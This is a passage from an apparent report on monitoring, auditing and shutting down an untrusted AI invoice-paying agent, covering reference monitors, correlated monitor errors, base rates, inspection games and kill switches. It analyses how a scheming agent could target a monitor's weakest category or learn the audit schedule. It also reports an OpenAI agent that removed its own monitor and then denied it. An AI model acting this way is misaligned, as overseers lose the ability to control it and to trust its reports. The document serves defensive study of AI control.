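A gate like the one Khan built could serve as a reference monitor if it stood between the invoice agent's harness and the bank. The company gives the bank credentials to the gate instead of the agent, so every payment has to go through the gate. To make the gate tamper-proof, the company runs it on a separate machine and ensures that the agent cannot edit the gate's code, limits or list of approved accounts. The gate can approve a payment if the account is on the list, the invoice is unpaid and the amount is below $10,000. Two engineers could read the code for those rules in an afternoon. They could not check a language model that way, so a model that judges whether a payment looks suspicious can add to the gate but cannot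 replace it.

Such a gate checks whether an action is permitted, but not its purpose. It would pass an inflated invoice from an approved supplier, and it would not detect the agent emailing confidential prices to a competitor, because email does not go through it. The gate limits an agent's harmful actions to those the rules permit, and someone still has to look for them.

### Nadella's essay and the Five Eyes guidance

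Anderson's idea has recently reappeared in advice to companies. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay posted on X on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cites a security principle from the 1970s that no program should be able to bypass or alter the controls on its own permissions. This principle combines the first two requirements of a reference monitor, although Nadella mentions neither the term nor the Anderson report. He asks companies to surround models with predictable, conventional software and to test the whole system continuously, including against attacks, but he does not include the third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify.

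Nadella mainly proposes that companies treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders, by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and containing them. A company should decide for itself what a model may do, whatever the model's supplier promises. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task.

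Several of the essay's other principles concern evidence. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, and no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about it. Nadella says companies' ability to see a model's written reasoning is non-negotiable but not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make what a model writes reliably reflect its actual reasoning. Having models check one another is also useful, but can leave a company with one opaque model checking another.

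In a passage that Financial Express quotes, Nadella wants models treated as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or be compromised. His essay sets aside alignment, the problem of giving models the aims their makers intend, and his reasons don't extend to a model that works against its operator without being compromised. His safeguards would still help in that case, since a rule that a model may not control the evidence about itself is just as useful against a scheming model as against a hijacked one.

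Nadella does not say what evidence should lead someone to pull the emergency brake, or what to do next if the company finds no intruder. A plan for an untrusted model would need to cover both. The principle that an important outcome should not depend on a single model helps with shared faults, but it is only a partial answer because, as NDTV Profit (2026) notes, using different models cannot eliminate every risk.

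The essay followed a series of disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about models acting in unintended ways, as Mijares Torres (2026) recounts in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*. Microsoft sells AI models and infrastructure to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in how those companies set up their controls. Others in the industry voiced support, according to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described the new situation as "zero trust", a security term for never granting a user or system access merely because it seems trustworthy.

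The Five Eyes guidance goes a little further towards treating the agent as untrusted. Most of it deals with design faults, excessive privileges and intruders, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may hide their true capabilities or conceal security weaknesses they find. They advise companies to test regularly whether an agent can get past its monitors, its filters and the people who approve its actions, which makes most sense if the agent itself might try to.

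Even so, several of the safeguards they recommend protect much better against an outsider than against an untrusted model:

| Recommended safeguard | If an outsider compromises the agent | If the model itself is untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot write to its logs | Protects the record | Protects the record |
| The agent cannot change its own privileges | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
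| The agent must prove it is running unmodified code | Can reveal tampering with the code | A scheming model passes, because nobody has modified it |
| Staff can return to an earlier version that behaved well | Can undo the outsider's changes | The earlier version may have had the same aims |
| Redundant agents check each other's output | Helps if the outsider has reached only one of them | Copies of one model may all have the same aims |
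| The agent gains more autonomy in stages | Limits early losses, but an attack may come later | The model may behave well until it has more access |

The guidance therefore mainly covers compromised agents, though some of its advice also applies to untrusted models. General advice can reasonably stop there, since every company that lets an agent read outside documents faces prompt injection, whatever the company believes about scheming.

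Neither document asks a company to rely on an agent's willingness to stop, and a company that assumes the agent may be adversarial should not rely on it at all. Developers do try to train models to be willing to stop. According to Mijares Torres, principles that Microsoft researchers published in September 2026 state that the company's models should not be engineered to escape human control or deceive users. A company may sensibly prefer a model built on such principles, because it is probably less likely to resist. But when the company tests its kill switch, it should assume that the training has failed, and count the stop as successful only if the harness, the credential service and the bank would enforce it against an agent that tried to carry on.

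## Who or what can be trusted to watch the agent?

The agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls a month, so software has to do most of the searching for harmful actions that a gate's rules allow. Another AI model is the obvious candidate for assessing actions that require judgement.

### Ability against trust

In trusted monitoring, the harness passes each action the untrusted model proposes to a second model, along with the task and the relevant records. The second model scores how suspicious the action looks, and any action above a set threshold goes to a person. The company usually trusts the second model because it seems too weak to plan and hide a scheme, but its scores may still be wrong quite often.

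A company choosing a model to watch the agent has to trade ability against trust. The strongest available model would understand the agent's work best, but scheming is hardest to rule out in that model, and the agent may run on the same one. A weaker model is easier to trust but understands less. For example, it may not grasp the effect of a costly clause buried in a supplier contract that the agent accepts.

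*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Weaker models scored too high because some of their wrong answers matched mistakes in the key, and stronger models scored too low because some of their right answers were marked wrong where the key was mistaken. A weak monitor watching a strong agent would probably make both kinds of error, flagging good work it could not follow and passing bad work that looked right to it.

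Checking an invoice agent's work often takes less ability than doing it. A monitor that could not work out what a supplier wants from a muddled email thread may still be able to compare the account number on a payment with the one on file. The company can also give the monitor records that the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's list of payments. The trade-off between a monitor's trustworthiness and its ability is most severe for work that is difficult to check even with good records, such as legal terms or long pieces of code.

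### Five checkers compared

A company can choose among at least five kinds of checker, and can combine them:

| Checker | Competence | Independence from the agent | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | High for cases someone foresaw, none for others | Complete, if the agent cannot edit them | Milliseconds | Cheap to run, laborious to maintain |
| A weaker model | Moderate, and poor on the agent's hardest work | Good on aims, partial on mistakes | Usually faster than the agent | Low |
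| A copy of the same model | As high as the agent's | Poor on both aims and mistakes | Similar to the agent | High if it rereads everything |
| Another developer's strong model | High | Better on aims, but with many mistakes in common | Similar to the agent | High, and a second supplier handles the company's data |
| People | High when they are attentive | Good on aims, but they depend on the evidence they receive | Minutes or longer | Highest per action |

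Fixed rules cannot scheme, and a language model's mistakes do not affect them, but their scope is limited. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that permissions usually apply to one action at a time, while many of the harms companies fear come from a sequence of actions. For example, an agent that may read a confidential price list and may also send email can leak the prices without breaking a rule.

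Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule that takes account of what the agent has already done. For example, once the invoice agent has opened the price list, the harness could block emails to outsiders until the task ends. They give no test results for their framework, and somebody still has to think of each dangerous sequence in advance. Upkeep is a burden too. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes sandboxes, which confine an agent's tools to an isolated area, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

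A copy of the agent's own model can follow everything the agent does, but it has the same blind spots and can be too lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate an action they have just taken as safer than the same action presented in a new conversation. A company that uses a copy should therefore start a new conversation for each check. It should also test the setup on actions the model itself produced, because the bias was weaker or absent for actions from other sources. A new conversation does not remove the shared blind spots or any hidden aim the two copies have in common.

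Buying the monitor from another developer makes it less likely that the monitor and the agent share a hidden aim, but they may still make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

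Similarity between models matters for monitoring because a model tends to approve of answers like its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. All nine markers favoured models that made mistakes similar to theirs, even after the study allowed for each model's accuracy.

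Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. But a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

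A company can investigate whenever any one of its 15 monitors raises an alarm, rather than having them vote. It would then investigate problems that only one monitor flags, but it would also have to investigate the false alarms from all 15.

These studies concern unintentional mistakes on exam-style questions, and none measured whether models share aims. A company can get a more relevant figure from its own records by collecting the wrong payments its agent has made and counting how many a proposed monitor would have approved. A monitor with an excellent general score may do badly on that set.

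People are the most independent of the model's aims, but they tire. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several subscription plans, so that a model checks actions a person previously had to approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the model blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, but the model's rate did not change.

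Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had no project of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The result is therefore good evidence that people are poor at reviewing a long stream of mostly harmless requests. It is weaker evidence about how well an engineer would guard a live system, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

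The trial also gives a rough measure of how much the model's mistakes overlap with people's. The model let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. If their refusals had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the model were apparently harder for people to catch too. Having a person check every command alongside the model would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to only 943.

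People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action but 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. Many of those users may have wanted something different, but they had evidently read the plan. This is a reason to have people review only a small number of cases (the audit budget concerns how many they can handle) and to show them the whole history of the task. Kaptein and colleagues note that a reviewer who sees only the last step may approve it without knowing about an earlier violation.

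The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve an action of moderate risk before it is taken, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. For the invoice agent, a routine payment might need approval from one monitor, and a change to a supplier's bank details might need approval from a monitor and a member of staff.

### Why most alarms are false

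Even a monitor that is rarely wrong can produce alarms that are nearly always wrong. Say that 10 of the invoice agent's 1,000,000 actions in a month are harmful, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. The share of alarms that are right is

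9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the harmful cases are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the idea to software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless activity, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. For two thirds of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.001 per cent.

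Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes the result, as the same arithmetic shows for the invoice agent:

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. Nobody had yet tested this for intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. The drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers, from 17 to 5 per cent, suggests something similar, though they were approving requests rather than answering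 alarms.

A monitor whose alarms are right 0.9 per cent of the time is still worth having. A reviewer who examined all 1,009 flagged actions would find 9 of the 10 harmful ones, while one who examined 1,009 actions picked at random would most likely find none, because the expected number is 0.01. The monitor therefore makes each examination about 900 times more likely to find a harmful action. But a single alarm is very weak evidence against the agent, though it is a reason to look at the action.

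A second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms. If it examines only the 1,009 flagged actions, keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones, about 8 true and 100 false alarms remain, so about 7.5 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. This works only if the second monitor can tell apart cases that the first could not. If both models make the same mistakes, the second would flag the same harmless payments and remove few false alarms.

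### When the average misleads

The 90 per cent in this example is an average, and how much it is worth depends on who or what chooses the harmful actions. Imagine that the company tests its monitor on ten kinds of harm, with the same number of test cases for each. The monitor catches 98 per cent of the cases in nine of the kinds and 18 per cent in the tenth. The average is

(9 × 98 + 18) / 10 = 90 per cent.

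Under the ordinary assumption, nothing steers the agent's failures towards the tenth kind. If the month's 10 harmful actions are spread evenly across the kinds, the monitor will catch about 9, as the average suggests. An agent working against the company could make all 10 actions of the tenth kind, and the monitor would then probably catch about 2. The relevant figure for planning against such an agent is therefore the 18 per cent catch rate for the tenth kind.

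The agent would have to know or guess which kind the monitor handles badly. If it picks that kind with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the others, the monitor catches 98 − 80*p* per cent of its harmful actions. An agent that picks at random has a *p* of 0.1, which gives the 90 per cent average again. If the agent guesses right half the time, the monitor catches 58 per cent. The company usually cannot measure *p*, so it is safest to plan for the worst case, though the actual detection rate may be higher.

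This can change which monitor the company should buy. A rival that caught 80 per cent of every kind of harmful action would look worse on average, missing 2 in 10 where the first monitor misses 1. But if an agent chose the kind of action each monitor was worst at catching, the rival would still miss 2 in 10, while the first would miss about 8.

An 18 per cent chance of detecting each harmful action adds up if the agent has to act repeatedly. If the checks are independent, an agent that takes 10 harmful actions has about a 14 per cent chance (0.82 to the tenth power) of escaping detection every time. A low detection rate therefore offers some protection against a theft spread over many payments, but little against a single action that does all the damage. Independence is doubtful, though, because a monitor that misses one action will often miss similar ones.

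Axelsson recognised a version of this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of the same work. Axelsson notes that the calculation treats every intrusion alike, whereas a real detector has to deal with many kinds and may respond differently to each. Measuring each kind separately takes more testing. With ten kinds and 50 test cases for each, the average rests on 500 cases, but the result for the tenth kind rests on only 50. If 9 of those are caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 31 per cent. Testing also gives no rate for a kind of harm that nobody thought to test.

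### Checking before an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor can review an action later from the logs, or check it before the harness carries it out, which can prevent the harm. In an example from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The checking model blocked the attempt, and the user was able to decide what to do. A later review would have happened after the report was already public.

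Checking actions beforehand causes delay and sometimes blocks an action wrongly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that it may have a small effect on the cost and waiting time of each tool call. If a check takes two seconds, checking all 1,000,000 of the invoice agent's calls adds about 556 hours of waiting a month, spread across the tasks running at the same time. Checking only the 10,000 payments adds less than six hours. A check beforehand also has to rely on what the agent has done so far, so it may allow the harmless-looking first step of a harmful sequence.

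Offline monitoring, which takes place after the agent has acted, can cover the whole sequence of actions, compare many tasks and use slower, more capable checkers without holding up the work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies do this with the agents they use themselves. Models read the records of the agents' work and flag suspicious activity, and people then examine the flagged activity. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded this kind of monitoring to cover most of its other internal use of its most advanced agents.

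Such a review can be very large and still find incidents late. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched 481 million records for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 1.9 per cent, for closer review. No team of people could have read them all. Anthropic used its own models to help, along with tools for examining what happens inside a model, so the checkers were not fully independent of the agents under review. Even so, Anthropic took until August to find one incident from January.

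OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitoring by planting invented records of harmful behaviour and checking whether the monitors flag them. GovAI argues that the two companies publish too little for outsiders to judge the result. Anthropic reports the share of planted records that its monitors flag, but not the share that gets through the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every record that employees had independently flagged, which would mean little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

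The later stages can miss much of what a monitor flags. If a monitor flags 90 per cent of the planted records, a filter passes on 80 per cent of those, and reviewers recognise 75 per cent of what reaches them, the process catches 54 per cent of the planted records. GovAI therefore wants companies to publish the results for each stage, along with the share of all activity they monitor and the time between an attack and its detection.

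How long a company can wait to review an agent's action depends on when the action becomes irreversible. The invoice agent's payments wait at the bank until 5 p.m., so a review that flags a wrong payment by 4 p.m. leaves an hour to cancel it. If the review runs overnight, the company can only ask for the money back. An email to a supplier goes out immediately, so a monitor can stop a harmful one only by checking it before it is sent.

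## How much auditing is enough?

A company that has people audit part of its agent's work has to decide how many actions they examine and which ones. A fairly small sample of payments will usually reveal the problem if bad ones turn up at random, but it may reveal almost nothing if the agent chooses which payment to corrupt.

### Sampling for faults

Factories have long checked the quality of their goods with random samples, and the finance team can do the same with payments. If a share *p* of payments is faulty, one random audit misses the faults with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* audits all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

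1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose 1 per cent of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly payments are faulty. If the team audits 300 payments, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty payment. Assuming each audit takes 20 minutes, that is 100 hours of work a month, less than one full-time job. Finding one fault is often enough, because faults tend to share a cause. If a bad data import caused the fault, the team can look up every other payment that used the same import.

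If only one of the 10,000 payments is bad, the chance that a sample includes it is the share of payments audited. A sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance, and the team would need to audit 9,500 payments for a 95 per cent chance. The formula above treats each audit as a fresh draw, which is accurate only for samples that are small compared with the total. Auditing 9,500 payments would take nearly 3,200 hours a month, the work of about 20 full-time staff, so the company would save little by using an agent.

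If the agent is merely faulty, the company can tolerate this. A fault that affects one payment in 10,000 will probably hit an average one and cost about $4,000. But an agent working against the company could make its one bad payment the largest of the month, so a low rate of bad payments would not keep the loss small.

### When the inspected party picks the moment

Arms control negotiators faced this problem in the 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. The inspected country may tamper with the pool being sampled to make a violation harder to find. Game theorists call such problems inspection games. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes later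 applications to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The other side can count the inspections and cheats at most once. An inspection always catches cheating that happens in the same period.

Suppose the finance team can audit the agent's work thoroughly on only one of the next three days, and the agent can tell when the audit has been used. The agent gains 1 if it cheats successfully and loses 1 if the team catches it. The team's best plan is to audit on the first day with probability 1/4. If it still has the audit on the second day, it audits then with probability 1/3, and otherwise it audits on the third. The overall chances for the three days are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The team usually delays the audit because once it is used, the agent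 can cheat on a later day at no risk. Under this plan, cheating on the first day gains the agent 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 on average, and it cannot do better by waiting.

If the agent could not tell whether the audit had happened, the team could pick any of the three days with equal probability. The agent's expected gain would then fall to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. So it is worth hiding from the agent which records the auditors have opened, a step a company might otherwise skip.

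A field experiment in Chile tested how cheaters respond to inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the government to randomly assign street markets to unpredictable inspections, predictable inspections or none, and sent researchers posing as shoppers to see who was still selling hake. Compared with no inspections, unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

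Inspecting twice a week also seemed to work less well than inspecting once a week, with a reduction of 7 points compared with 16, though the difference was not statistically significant. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors who saw more inspections learned to evade them faster. Some hid the fish in coolers, and others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. After four visits, nearly every vendor still selling hake did one or the other. AI agents are very different from fish vendors, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks could learn in a similar way if it finds out which of its payments the auditors questioned.

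### Deterrence and its limits

Some audits work by discouraging the cheating in the first place. Let *q* be the chance that the team audits a given payment, *G* what the agent gains from a bad payment that gets through, and *L* what it loses if the team catches it. The agent's expected return from cheating is

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*,

which is negative when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 9, auditing just over 10 per cent of payments, or a little over 1,000 a month, is enough. The team might never find a bad payment, because the agent would have no reason to make one.

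Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms treaties and applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who considers only money will buy a ticket if the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, inspectors would have to check more than 1 passenger in 20. Munich's real figures roughly fitted the rule. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, although the theory predicted they would break even. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors and so faced a lower risk than the average passenger.

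The company does not need to keep its audit rate secret. In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues consider a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. They assume that employees know the audit plan and respond in whatever way suits them best, so the plan has to work even when it is public. The hospital only has to keep each random choice of what to check unpredictable. Von Stengel finds that an inspector can do better by committing to a random schedule in advance, because the other side then follows the rules as long as any inspections remain.

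In Blocki and colleagues' model, the hospital also chooses how harshly to punish. It has to balance the benefit of a harsher punishment, which raises *L* and so reduces the audits needed, against the risk of creating a fearful workplace. With an AI agent, it is unclear what the punishment would be. The company can shut the model down or replace it, but whether the agent would count that as a loss depends on its aims, which the company does not know. If the agent does not mind being caught, *L* is 0 and *G* / (*G* + *L*) equals 1, so no audit rate short of checking everything would deter it.

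*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the penalty for a false claim, such as one made to get welfare benefits or a loan, is at least as large as the payment. Someone who knew an audit was coming would therefore have no reason to lie. A legislature can arrange this by setting fines, but a company cannot do the same for a model whose aims are unknown.

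The formula also assumes that an agent loses its gain when the auditors catch it. If they examine the payment after the money has gone, the agent may keep *G* and still suffer *L*. Its expected return is then *G* − *qL*, and only an audit rate above *G*/*L* deters it. If *L* is smaller than *G*, even auditing every payment will not deter it.

For both reasons, a company that makes the adversarial assumption should hold each payment it selects until the audit is finished, so that the audit can stop a bad payment even if the consequences would not deter the agent. At a 10 per cent audit rate, however, 90 per cent of bad payments still go out. If the company withdraws the agent as soon as it catches one, an average of 9 will already have gone out, worth $36,000 at $4,000 each. At the 3 per cent rate of the 300-payment sample, the average is about 32, worth about $129,000. A company may be able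 to absorb such losses, but it could not rely on random audits to stop a single bad payment of $5 million. It would have to audit every payment above some limit and use random audits only for those below it.

### Dividing a small audit budget

Between those extremes, the team has to decide how to divide its time. Suppose each day it has one large payment and one small one, and time to audit only one before they go out. A bad large payment would do 9 units of damage and a bad small one would do 1. The auditor always recognises a bad payment.

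If the team tosses a coin, an agent working against it would corrupt the large payment, which gets through half the time, for an expected loss of 4.5. The team can reduce this by auditing the large payment more often. Let *a* be the chance that it picks the large one. The expected loss is 9(1 − *a*) if the agent corrupts the large payment and *a* if it corrupts the small one. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal:

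9(1 − *a*) = *a*, so *a* = 0.9.

With a 0.9/0.1 split, the expected loss is 0.9 whichever payment the agent corrupts.

A team making the ordinary assumption would probably look at past errors instead. Say that 95 per cent of them were in small payments, perhaps because those come from many occasional suppliers with untidy invoices. Dividing the audits in the same proportion works well if future errors follow the pattern, but badly if an agent can choose:

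| How the team divides its audits (large/small) | Expected loss per bad payment if errors follow the past | Expected loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| By past errors (5%/95%) | 0.48 | 8.55 |
| Equally (50%/50%) | 0.70 | 4.50 |
| To minimise the worst case (90%/10%) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Large payments only (100%/0%) | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Preparing for the worst case roughly doubles the loss from ordinary errors, from 0.48 to 0.90, but cuts the worst-case loss by almost nine tenths. Always auditing the large payment is nearly as good as the best split, so a team that finds randomising awkward can follow that rule instead. The agent could then corrupt small payments without risk of an audit, but each would do only 1 unit of damage.

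The same method works for more than two payments. The team audits each one often enough to bring its expected loss down to a common level, and skips any that could not do that much damage even if unaudited. If a third payment could do 3 units of damage, and the team could still do only one audit, it should audit the largest with probability 0.75, the new one with probability 0.25, and the smallest never. The worst-case loss rises to 2.25 because the same amount of auditing has to cover more potential damage.

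In real cases, an agent's gain may differ from the company's loss, and some auditors can examine only certain things. Blocki and colleagues give an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal plan when gains, losses and punishments vary. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends this to several auditors with restricted reach, such as managers who audit only the people reporting to them. A company is unlikely to know the numbers well enough to need such precision, but it can estimate how much damage each kind of payment could do, which is mainly what it needs for a split like the one above.

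Moving auditors around in response to what the agent has been doing may not help. Das and colleagues find that adjusting audit rates after seeing the claims gives no advantage over well-chosen fixed rates, though the result assumes, among other things, many claimants who each have little effect on the total. Alarms from a monitor are a good reason to audit particular payments, but the team should keep some of its budget for random audits in case the agent knows what sets off the monitor.

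### What reviewers can manage

All these calculations assume that every audit is equally careful, but people tend to review less carefully when they have more to review.

The best measurement comes from code review, in which programmers check one another's proposed changes before adding them to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

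The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A comment is only a rough sign of attention, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. Still, the figures suggest that a company should set its audit budget by how many thorough reviews its staff complete. If it counts approvals instead, doubling the reviewers' workload will seem to double the budget even if they complete no more thorough reviews than before.

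The company saw no rise in the share of changes it later had to undo, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often. That is reassuring about ordinary faults, although He and colleagues note that these measures can miss defects and outages. They would be little help in detecting a model that rarely caused harm and hid it well, because nobody undoes a change that seems to work.

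Reviewers also need to be able to recognise bad payments. If an auditor recognises only half of them, auditing 10 per cent of payments deters no better than a perfect auditor checking 5 per cent, and the company in the deterrence example would have to audit 20 per cent. Poor recognition also reduces the benefit of dividing the audit budget well. In the two-payment example, a team with the same 50 per cent recognition rate that always audited the large payment would still leave an expected loss of 4.5, the same as a perfect auditor who chose between the payments by tossing a coin. The company can estimate the recognition rate by planting invented bad payments, some of them subtle, as OpenAI and Anthropic do to test their monitors. If the rate is low, training the reviewers or giving them better records may help more than extra audits.

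Another way to test reviewers is to ask them to explain what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to build AI. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The people questioned must answer without help from AI. If they cannot explain the design and how the work was done, development of that piece stops until they can.

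Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They expect that auditing reviewers' understanding of a sample of approvals would reveal widespread failures without slowing the work much, and they hope the prospect of an audit will make people check more carefully. No trial of these audits has provided evidence for either effect. Their reasoning about samples does fit the earlier arithmetic, since a habit of approving work unread would show up in many places, while a sample would probably miss a single badly understood change. A finance manager could try a small version by choosing ten approved payments a month and asking the reviewer of each why it was right.

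### The cost of finding out late

Human fraud shows how long deliberate harm can continue despite ordinary controls. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they work for. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, as Accounting Today reports, and the median loss was $104,000. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. These figures cover only detected frauds, so the true durations and losses may be greater.

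Tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A company that replaces most of its accounts department with an agent may therefore lose many of the people who would have noticed something odd. Suppliers can still complain when they are not paid, but they have no reason to complain about an overpayment.

The company can find faults sooner, without paying for more audits, by spreading the audits over the month. In the first example, 1 per cent of the agent's payments are faulty, which costs about $13,000 a day. If the team does all 300 audits at the end of the month, it will probably find the problem, but only after the company has lost $400,000. If it audits ten randomly chosen payments every day, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault each day. On average it will find one after about ten days, when the loss is around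 $130,000.

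## When should suspicion alone stop an agent?

After an audit or an alarm, the finance team can be left with one odd action, no loss so far, and an agent that is still running. Waiting for a loss could be a serious mistake if the agent is working against the company, because the first loss may be large. But stopping a sound agent wastes a day's work. The team has to weigh both how likely bad intent is and how much harm each mistake would do.

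### Damage and intent as triggers

A circuit breaker acts on something the company can count. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a typical one, which disables an agent when the same records trigger it more often than a preset limit allows. It exists to save money on runaway agents, and nobody has to work out why the agent keeps running.

Shutting down an agent on suspicion means acting on evidence about what it is trying to do. One event may be enough, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an OpenAI agent that was copying code from another project on 6 October 2026 removed its own monitor, then told the programmer it had not. A breaker that measures errors or spending would not have detected this.

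OpenAI could not tell whether this agent and another that had switched off security alerts three days earlier were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring. A single act often has several possible explanations, so a company that waits for proof of intent may never stop an agent in time.

Some business software already lets people stop an agent on suspicion alone. MuleSoft, which sells tools for connecting business systems, lists flagged agents on a security page. According to its instructions, a person reads each agent's history and then either quarantines the agent or clears the flags. Under the EU's AI Act, a company using a high-risk AI system must suspend it if the company has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, even if it has caused no harm. Perez objects that the Act does not specify how much evidence that takes.

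### How much suspicion is enough?

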